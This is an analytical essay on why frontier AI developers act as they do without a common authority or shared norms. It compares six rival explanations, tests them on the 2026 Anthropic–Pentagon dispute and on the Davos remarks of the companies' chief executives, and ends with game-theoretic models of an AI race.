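# Explaining and predicting how frontier AI developers behave without a common authority or shared norms

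## The companies, the missing authority and the conduct to be explained

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Only a handful exist. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computing capacity, and they keep much of their work secret, including how long they test a model and the results. Regulators, investors, journalists and safety researchers who want to know what such a company will do next mostly must infer it from outside.

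Frontier AI developers have no common authority, meaning a body that can make and enforce one rule for all the competing companies. They also have few shared norms, meaning standards that developers follow because they accept them and expect others to do the same, and not only because it benefits them. This makes their conduct harder to explain and predict than conduct in other dangerous industries. An airline's conduct depends largely on what the aviation regulator permits, and a surgeon's on what other surgeons consider proper. To explain how AI developers behave, researchers have borrowed from international relations, game theory and the study of organisations. They have only a short record to study, because the companies' first written safety rules date from 2023.

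### Who the developers are

Lists of frontier AI developers differ on the marginal cases. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the leading edge, with a "maybe" for Elon Musk's xAI. They place Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen about six months behind. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, adds the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model comes close to the leading American models on several coding tests, and cites a count of at least seven capable Chinese developers. Any explanation of how the leaders behave has to include the followers, because a leader thinking about delaying a release has to consider which competitors could fill the gap half a year later.

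OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation has since October 2025 controlled a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held 27% at the time of that change, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The company is still private and needs a great deal of capital. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would be its most important business measure. Annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, about 20% short of the company's goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

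Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 and began trading at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, a record according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides power differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect and remove a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, explanations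 of Anthropic's conduct that rely on the trust focus on the weaker party. Observers disagree on whether the company makes money. The Korea Times calls it unprofitable, while Mowshowitz counts a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and attributes the reported loss to an accounting revaluation.

Google DeepMind and Meta are in a more comfortable position because advertising pays for much of their AI work, so neither has to depend on revenue from its models. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, as Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* recounts, so Musk's Grok models now belong to a listed rocket and satellite company. SpaceX took in $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter, but KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as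 AI business surges* attributes most of that to renting out computing capacity rather than to Grok.

Among the Chinese developers, Qwen is part of Alibaba, a listed technology group, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. In contrast, he thinks it is still an open question in the United States whether firms or the state should govern AI.

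The American companies also invest in and supply one another. Alphabet and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest backers, and Microsoft has also invested in it, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic and Google both rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Grok. So when Anthropic wins a customer from Google DeepMind, Alphabet loses a sale but gains on its Anthropic shares. SpaceX may also collect rent when Anthropic trains a larger model. A theory that treats these companies as separate players who simply want to beat each other therefore rests on a partly wrong assumption.

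### No enforcer above them

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account of life without a common authority in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He called the international system anarchic, meaning that nobody above the states is entitled to command them and able to enforce those commands. Each state therefore has to look after itself and consider what the others could do to it. He did not mean that the system was chaotic, since states trade, form alliances and keep most of their treaties. States can cooperate, but a state that does so risks that its partner will not.

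Waltz based this account partly on an analogy with firms in a market, so applying it to AI companies returns it to one of its sources. He also recognized that the analogy is limited, because governments constrain markets with product standards, antitrust law and securities regulation, and firms fend for themselves only within those limits. AI companies face such limits too. Explaining their conduct depends on whether any of these limits covers the matter in dispute, which is how fast and how carefully they may proceed.

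Four laws aimed at frontier developers are in force or about to be. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three American laws, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the New York law's thresholds.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models also risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | Text of the Act |
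| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | National Law Review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits | The Paypers |

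New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Every three months, these large developers will have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Where a company is based does not determine whether the law applies, so in principle it could reach a developer in China whose model New Yorkers use, though it is unclear whether New York could collect a fine there.

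The fines are small relative to revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and OpenAI, at $50 billion a year, takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for OpenAI, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Of the powers in the four laws, this power over models comes closest to a way to slow developers down. But it applies to one model at a time and only within the EU, and none of the laws limits how fast developers may train or release models.

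No US federal statute does either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on 2 December 2026 as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The White House has at times worked against state rules without replacing them with a federal one. In February it called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable", and the bill then died in the state senate (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

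The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, deals with transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors, and that a business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. With Democrats about to take over both chambers, some of these proposals may pass in 2027. Only the business group's proposal would create anything like a common authority over release, and that authority would not extend beyond the United States.

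The US government has some authority over these companies, and in June 2026 it showed that it can stop one of them very quickly. Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, according to Fried, the government issued an export-control directive ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future models before release. While the order was in force, officials asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, and OpenAI did so.

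This is a kind of authority, and a theory that ignores it will get some predictions badly wrong. But the government used it on particular companies and models, under powers meant for exports, and then partly reversed itself. The courts have not settled how far such powers go. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. A federal judge blocked the designation, but an appeals court declined Anthropic's request for a stay in the related case. Anarchy in Waltz's sense therefore describes the developers' situation fairly well on speed, but rather badly on foreigners' access or military sales. It describes the situation between American and Chinese developers almost without qualification, since no body can bind both.

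### Shared words, thin agreement

The developers state similar aims and publish similar kinds of documents. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind has similar documents.

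There is much less agreement on what the words require. OpenAI's framework grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, Google DeepMind uses a set of Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels. The companies have not agreed on how to convert one scale into another. The same gap appeared in the June episode. Anthropic argued that the problem behind the order was limited, fell short of a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards in general) and resembled problems in other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish how serious a weakness has to be before a developer should withdraw a model that millions of people already use, and the two sides seem to have argued without a standard that both accepted.

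OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published frameworks before any law required them to, which may reflect a norm. But publishing a framework also cost little, reassured customers and may have helped to head off stricter rules, so we cannot tell from publication alone whether the companies accepted a norm or acted out of self-interest. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of such a commitment comes when keeping it is expensive.

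Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take the more expensive step of slowing down only if the industry does. This meets half of the definition of a shared norm, because the company endorses the standard but does not count on others to follow it. Several developers signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, but that is not yet evidence that they expect each other to act on it.

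### Five kinds of conduct

"How AI companies behave" is too broad to explain. Five narrower kinds of conduct leave traces that someone can date or count.

- When companies release. The date sounds simple, but Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and sold a related model to the public in June. An explanation has to name the release it is about.
- How long they test, meaning the time between the first complete version of a model and its release, and what testers could do in that time. Outsiders rarely see the starting date.
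- What they disclose: system cards, incident reports, evaluation results, and how soon after the event these appear.
- Whether they keep promises. Some promises are easy to check, such as Anthropic's pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A promise to benefit humanity is close to impossible to check. The commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 lie somewhere in between.
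- When they slow down, by delaying a release, pausing training or limiting who may use a model.

The last kind, unilateral restraint, means that a company slows, delays or limits its work without a matching step by its rivals. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April qualifies, because the company itself chose to keep a model that could find and exploit software flaws away from the public. By contrast, it shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June to comply with an order. Counting both actions as evidence of a cautious company, or both as evidence of government pressure, would mix two different causes.

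### What makes a theory of this conduct empirical

An empirical theory states when it applies, predicts something observable, and could turn out wrong. Much of what people say about AI companies can't be proved wrong. Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as competition grows, including from open Chinese models that answer almost anything. If someone turned her question into the claim that competition erodes safety, no evidence could count against it. A company that loosened its safeguards would confirm the claim, and a company that tightened them would be said to be resisting the pressure.

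A testable version of the claim might be that Claude's rate of refusal on a fixed set of dangerous requests will fall within six months of the release of an open Chinese model that matches Claude on standard tests. Anyone with access to the models can run the set before and after the release. If the rate holds steady or rises, the claim was wrong in that case, and its defender has to explain why or give it up.

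Such a theory needs more than the absence of a common authority. That absence is the same for all the developers at all times, so it cannot explain why one company held a model back while another did not, or why the same company acted differently in April and in June. Waltz accepted a similar limit when he claimed to explain the pressures on states and the patterns that recur among them, but said that explaining a particular state's foreign policy required a different theory.

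Predicting what a particular company will do also requires factors that vary, such as who controls its board, how badly it needs revenue, how far ahead it is or which law has just taken effect. One such law is due to take effect in New York on 1 January 2027. If developers time their incident reports to meet legal deadlines, the delay between learning of a serious incident and reporting it should shrink after that date, from up to 15 days, California's limit, towards New York's limit of 72 hours. If the delay was already under three days, or does not change, something other than the legal deadline determines it. A state office in New York and the companies themselves will hold most of the evidence.

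## Stating rival explanations so that they can fail

Most of what a frontier developer does has several plausible causes, and someone who considers only one will usually find evidence for it. It helps to write down the competing explanations before looking at the evidence, each with an observation that would count against it. For example, if developers report incidents faster after 1 January 2027, New York's deadline would be the obvious cause, but a rival's faster reporting or an insurer's concerns could have the same effect.

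Six explanations cover most of what people say about these companies. More than one can be true of the same decision, since a company can fear both its rivals and its regulator, but each can be wrong about a particular decision.

### Six explanations and how each would work

The most common explanation is the competitive dilemma, in which each company gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, though all would be better off if they slowed down together. Customers and researchers move to whoever has the best model, so a company that tests for an extra month loses sales whether or not its rivals also test for longer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the AI race as such a collective action problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) builds on that description to argue that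 US antitrust policy should let the companies cooperate on safety.

In an assurance problem, by contrast, a company prefers to slow down if its rivals do, but not to slow down alone. The political scientist Robert Jervis described rivalry between states partly in this way in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag, but will go after the hare if he suspects that another hunter is about to leave. AI companies in this position race because they fear being left behind, and would slow down if they could see the others slowing down.

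A third explanation is reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why a firm might keep a promise of quality that no court enforces. Customers who catch it cheating stop buying, and it loses more in future sales than it saved by cheating. An AI developer can lose staff and investors in the same way. Felstead grants that the market may reward safe AI, but thinks fierce competition can distort the calculation. A company that acts to protect its reputation should take more care over the safeguards that outsiders can check, because they can't punish failures they don't see.

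The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when the likeness does not make them work any better. They gave three mechanisms:

- Coercive pressure comes from the state and from anyone else on whom the organisation depends.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation that looks successful.
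- Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

All of this is plausible among AI developers. Nobody knows how much testing a dangerous model needs, and the people who design the tests move between a few companies. Because government coercion overlaps with a separate explanation, "imitation" below means only copying under uncertainty and the spread of professional habits.

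When two companies in the same position act differently, people usually explain the difference by their leaders' convictions. Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued in *Upper Echelons* (1984) that an organisation's choices partly reflect the experience and values of its top managers. This explanation should also cover internal governance, because a chief executive's beliefs affect what the company does only as far as the board, owners and staff allow. People misuse this explanation more than any other. They infer from a cautious act that the leader is cautious, then use the leader's caution to explain the act.

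Finally, developers may be responding to pressure from governments. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations give way to whoever controls the resources they cannot do without. For an AI developer, these include contracts, export licences and permission to sell. Government pressure does not always favour caution. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

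| Explanation | Argued by | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive dilemma | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | When a company can see that its close rivals have delayed their models, it keeps to its own schedule or speeds up | It delays too, although no rule or penalty makes it do so |
| Assurance problem | Jervis | When a company can see that its close rivals have delayed their models, it delays too | It keeps to its schedule anyway |
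| Reputation | Klein and Leffler | After a public failure that costs it users or staff, a company tightens the safeguards that outsiders can check and leaves the hidden ones alone | It loses users and changes nothing, or tightens the hidden safeguards just as much |
| Imitation | DiMaggio and Powell | Once a leading company adopts a safety practice, others adopt it within a year, including parts that do not suit their own products | The others wait for evidence that the practice works, or go their own way |
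| Convictions and governance | Hambrick and Mason | After a new chief executive or a new controlling group takes over, safety policy changes within a year, though the market and the law have not | New people take over and the policy stays the same |
| Government pressure | Pfeffer and Salancik | A company complies with an explicit official demand within weeks, and sooner the more it depends on that government | It refuses, although it believes the threat and the penalty is large |

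Anyone who uses these predictions has to define their terms first. A "close rival" might mean a company whose best model is less than six months behind, and a delay might have to last at least a month to count. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the rival was not close or the delay not long. A failed prediction counts against an explanation only for the developer it was tested on. If the assurance problem fails to explain xAI's behavior, it may still describe Google DeepMind's.

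### What similar safety frameworks show

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three documents have much the same structure, but at least four of the six explanations predict this similarity, so it isn't strong evidence for any one of them.

If reputation drives the companies, each needs a framework because customers and investors would wonder about a company without one. If imitation drives them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic because nobody knew what a good safety policy looked like. If convictions matter, we would expect similar documents from leaders who have worried about the same dangers for years, some of them in the same company. Governments also asked for frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its own days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments they would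 have one.

The assurance problem could be a fifth explanation, since a company that hopes its rivals will show restraint has a reason to tell them when it would stop. Even a company in a competitive dilemma could publish a framework, as long as the framework did not slow it down.

The similarity between companies' frameworks barely helps to distinguish copying from government pressure. Suppose someone thinks that similar frameworks had a 90% chance of appearing if the companies copy each other, and an 80% chance if governments press them. If she starts with even odds between the two explanations, the similarity moves her to odds of nine to eight, or 53% for copying. She would have stronger evidence if she found that one company's framework contains a passage that makes sense only for the business of the company that published first. If she gives such a passage a 60% chance under copying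 and a 10% chance under government pressure, finding it moves her from even odds to six to one, or 86% for copying.

The useful evidence is therefore in the details. The developers use different danger scales, which is weak evidence against wholesale copying, and the date of Google DeepMind's framework weakly supports government pressure. The cuts companies made when they later rewrote these documents should be stronger evidence than the fact that they published them.

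### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

The competitive dilemma and the assurance problem are particularly easy to confuse because in both, companies race while saying they wish they didn't have to. Two chief executives said roughly this at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on stage that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years before AI matches people at everything to his own of one or two. When asked on another panel whether he would support a pause if every company and every country joined, Hassabis answered "I think so", as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*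 reported. Amodei's agreement was only about a slower pace, not a pause.

Transformer concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook version of the competitive dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That description fits an assurance problem equally well. In both explanations, a company would rather that it and its rival both slow than that both race, and its worst outcome is to slow while the rival races. The explanations differ only in the company's favourite outcome. In a competitive dilemma that is to race while its rival slows, whereas in an assurance problem it is for both to slow.

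So in both cases, an executive would have reason to say "yes" if asked whether he would join a pause that included everyone. To tell the cases apart, an interviewer would have to ask what he would do if all his rivals had already stopped and nobody could punish him for continuing.

Amodei came closer to answering this than Hassabis did. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down. He said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But he added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

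If Amodei means what he says, he thinks American developers face an assurance problem among themselves and something closer to a competitive dilemma with their Chinese rivals. Enforcement is needed against a partner who would cheat even if the others kept their word, whereas mutual inspection would be enough in a pure assurance problem. But Amodei may have asked for enforcement only because he doubts that anyone could inspect a Chinese laboratory, in which case the assurance problem could extend to China as well. The difference matters to anyone designing an agreement, because inspection takes far fewer resources than penalties large enough to cancel the gains from cheating.

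### Why such talk is weak evidence

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even in a stag hunt. A player who plans to defect may still gain if the other cooperates, so he will make the same promise as an honest player. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive who intended to race while his rivals slowed would want them to believe he was ready to slow down, and so would a sincere one. Hearing a chief executive say he is ready should therefore hardly change anyone's mind about what he intends.

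Hassabis was also unlikely to be held to his promise, because nobody expected every company and country to agree on a pause in 2026. Sounding worried about the dangers may also help a company with regulators and with the researchers it hopes to hire. For Amodei, the argument supported a ban on chip sales that he already wanted, which would have slowed Chinese competitors but not Anthropic.

Hassabis went further in the summer, according to Semafor, when he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, frontier developers could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. This is somewhat better evidence, because the rule would delay Google's own products, but Google loses nothing unless the government acts on the idea.

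Both companies kept going after Davos, but it would be the opposite mistake to conclude from this that the two men were lying. Companies in an assurance problem would also be expected to keep going if their rivals had not slowed. Antitrust law may also have kept the two companies from agreeing to pause, since even sincere companies might decide against it on their lawyers' advice. Felstead lists an agreed pause among the ways developers could collaborate, and restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns that collaboration raises.

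*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) suggests several ways to identify the reasoning behind a company's decisions about its models. One is to count telling phrases in its documents and its leaders' statements, treating "value for money" as a sign of market reasoning and "fairness metrics" as a sign of professional reasoning. These counts would show how the company wants to sound, which may differ from how it makes decisions. The paper also suggests examining who has the right to decide and interviewing people inside the company. These methods seem more promising, but outsiders can rarely use either at a frontier developer.

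Analysts also cannot assume a motive from the kind of organisation. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, sent questionnaires to 12 decision makers. An executive at a large technology company reported making some choices for the social good, while an academic reported weighing projects by cost-effectiveness. Twelve self-reports are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat every company decision as a commercial one.

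### The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense made the same broad demand of two developers. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI signed a contract that met it. An event like this is useful for testing rival explanations because each one has to account for two different responses in the same week.

Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. The Department of War wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, Amodei refused to drop them (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and invoke the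 Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. The department had given Anthropic until 27 February, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won’t give US military unconditional AI use* (2026).

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company (quoted in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts, and promised to sue. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the letter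 Anthropic received the next day was as narrow as the company had said it would have to be.

OpenAI had reached its own agreement on 27 February and published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, retains control of its safeguards, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. On 2 March the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But its contractual limit on weapons follows existing law and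 policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a separate limit.

Even the terms of Anthropic's refusal are in dispute. Anthropic has always spoken of two exceptions, but Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television in November that the company also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, sounds partisan and is a fairly weak source. The contract and the terms of service would show who is right.

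Government pressure does not easily explain Anthropic's behaviour, because the company refused an explicit demand despite three threats. The threatened loss was much larger than Anthropic's 2025 contract with the department, which was worth up to $200 million, or about 2% of the annualised revenue of over $9 billion that Transformer reported in January. Read literally, Hegseth's ban would also have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which both back the company and supply the military. Anthropic's low dependence on the contract is therefore not enough to save the explanation, which fails here unless the company thought that the threat was a bluff or that the courts would stop it. Pressure may better explain the behaviour of OpenAI, which said that it wanted to ease relations between the department and the developers.

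A competitive dilemma fits OpenAI's behavior well. Anthropic turned down a customer and OpenAI took it within hours, as The Decoder noted. But OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic. A company that only wanted to get ahead would have had no reason to help its rival back in. These actions are also weak evidence, since OpenAI already had its contract and may have feared being designated next.

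If developers faced an assurance problem, OpenAI might have held out had it been sure that the others would too. Its request for common terms makes some sense on that view. But neither the assurance problem nor the competitive dilemma explains why Anthropic held out alone, because in both, a developer's worst outcome is being the only one to hold out.

Reputation best explains what OpenAI did next. Users rallied to Anthropic, and the Claude app passed ChatGPT to take first place in the App Store. The Decoder says that OpenAI felt the pressure when it published its terms and answered questions from the public. OpenAI then adopted stricter wording on surveillance, three days after the agreement, when it already had the contract and no new law required the change. This is close to the table's prediction that a developer will tighten a visible safeguard soon after a public loss.

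It is less clear that Anthropic refused for the sake of its reputation. The company could not know in February how users would react, and it has since claimed billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic is in a lawsuit, so it has reason to make that estimate large.

The similar red lines look like imitation. OpenAI may have adopted Anthropic's limits because nobody knew which military uses a respectable developer should refuse. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan observed in 1977 that organisations often adopt the expected formal rules but keep their daily work separate from them. Critics of OpenAI could say that it copied Anthropic's words and signed a looser contract. To support this claim, they would need to show that OpenAI wrote down its red lines only after seeing Anthropic's.

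Conviction is the explanation that best fits Anthropic's refusal. The company said that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei is not a pacifist, and his statement opened with the importance of using AI to defend democracies. But the argument is circular without evidence that the company held these convictions before it refused, and there is a little such evidence. In January, Transformer relayed a report that Hegseth had Anthropic in mind when he complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". So the company seems to have insisted on some limits before anyone gave it a deadline.

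Judges have also had to choose between rival explanations of the government's conduct. In August a California court struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that the government was punishing the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one. The majority found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Both courts had the same facts and record. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is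 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

The two findings lead to different predictions about other developers. If the refused term was the cause, a company that signs can criticise the department without being punished, but if speech was the cause, signing will not protect a critic. OpenAI's case is a mild test, because it signed and then publicly but very politely opposed the designation. The department went on to amend the contract rather than cancel it, which slightly favours the Washington majority.

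To separate the explanations, it would help more than any of this to know whether the department offered Anthropic, before its deadline ran out, the terms that OpenAI signed the same day. OpenAI writes that it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, says that Anthropic was content to continue under its old contract, but this does not show what other terms were available to it.

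If the department did not offer those terms, it treated the two companies differently, and we can infer much less about their leaders from their different responses. If it did offer them and Anthropic still said no, the cause lies inside Anthropic, and the main candidates are convictions and reputation. Knowing what its executives expected would help to decide between the two. If they expected Anthropic to lose more customers and staff than it gained by refusing, reputation cannot be the reason. The drafts and internal forecasts from the last week of February would show what the department offered and what the executives expected, and some of them may already be in the court record.

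## Deriving predictions from models of an AI race

Whether a frontier developer will stop when its rivals do depends on whether it faces an assurance problem or a competitive dilemma, and interviews with chief executives don't settle which it faces. Economists instead make assumptions about what a company earns, how dangerous further development is and what the companies can see of each other, then work out what a company that cares only about its own profits would do.

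None of the models below is based on data about how AI companies have behaved, so their numbers are illustrative. Forecasters can use them mostly to predict the direction of an effect and, sometimes, the condition under which it reverses.

### Cutting safety to finish first

In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

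A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is zero, no team has a reason to reduce safety. As e rises, each team will accept some extra danger for a better chance of winning. Since every team reasons this way, they all reduce safety and may end up with the same chances of winning as before.

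The safety levels that teams choose also depend on what they know about capabilities. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead over the runner-up, divided by e. At any higher level, the runner-up could gain by lowering its own safety enough to overtake the leader.

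With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, uninformed teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Informed leaders choose a safety level equal to their lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A leader who knows the runner-up is close behind takes more risk, and large leads are too rare to offset this added risk.

This seems to count against publishing benchmark results, but the model leaves out a great deal. Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that only one team in the model succeeds in building AI, so only that team's safety choice matters. The teams also choose only once, so none can slow down in response to another slowing down. Later models suggest that a race can be safer when teams know whether their rivals have stopped, which is different from knowing how capable those rivals are.

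### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos and asks why companies that would like to slow down together find it hard to do so. In the model, two companies advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company cannot start again after stopping, because rebuilding its research team and infrastructure may cost too much. A company that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but earns less as its rival moves ahead.

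Both companies face the same hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. The hazard depends on the frontier, the more advanced of their two technologies, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both companies stop. A company that stops alone gives up its growth and is still exposed to the risks its rival creates.

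If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier will end up between two bounds. The upper bound is where a company would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level, which is the most optimistic view it can take of its competitive position. Such a company continues as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than it raises the hazard, and at some point it no longer does.

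The race does not go past that point in any equilibrium. If both companies reach it and one stops, the other sees that its rival is no longer advancing and stops too. Each company therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and prefers to do so.

The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop. The model assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a company's own development, so the last company to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

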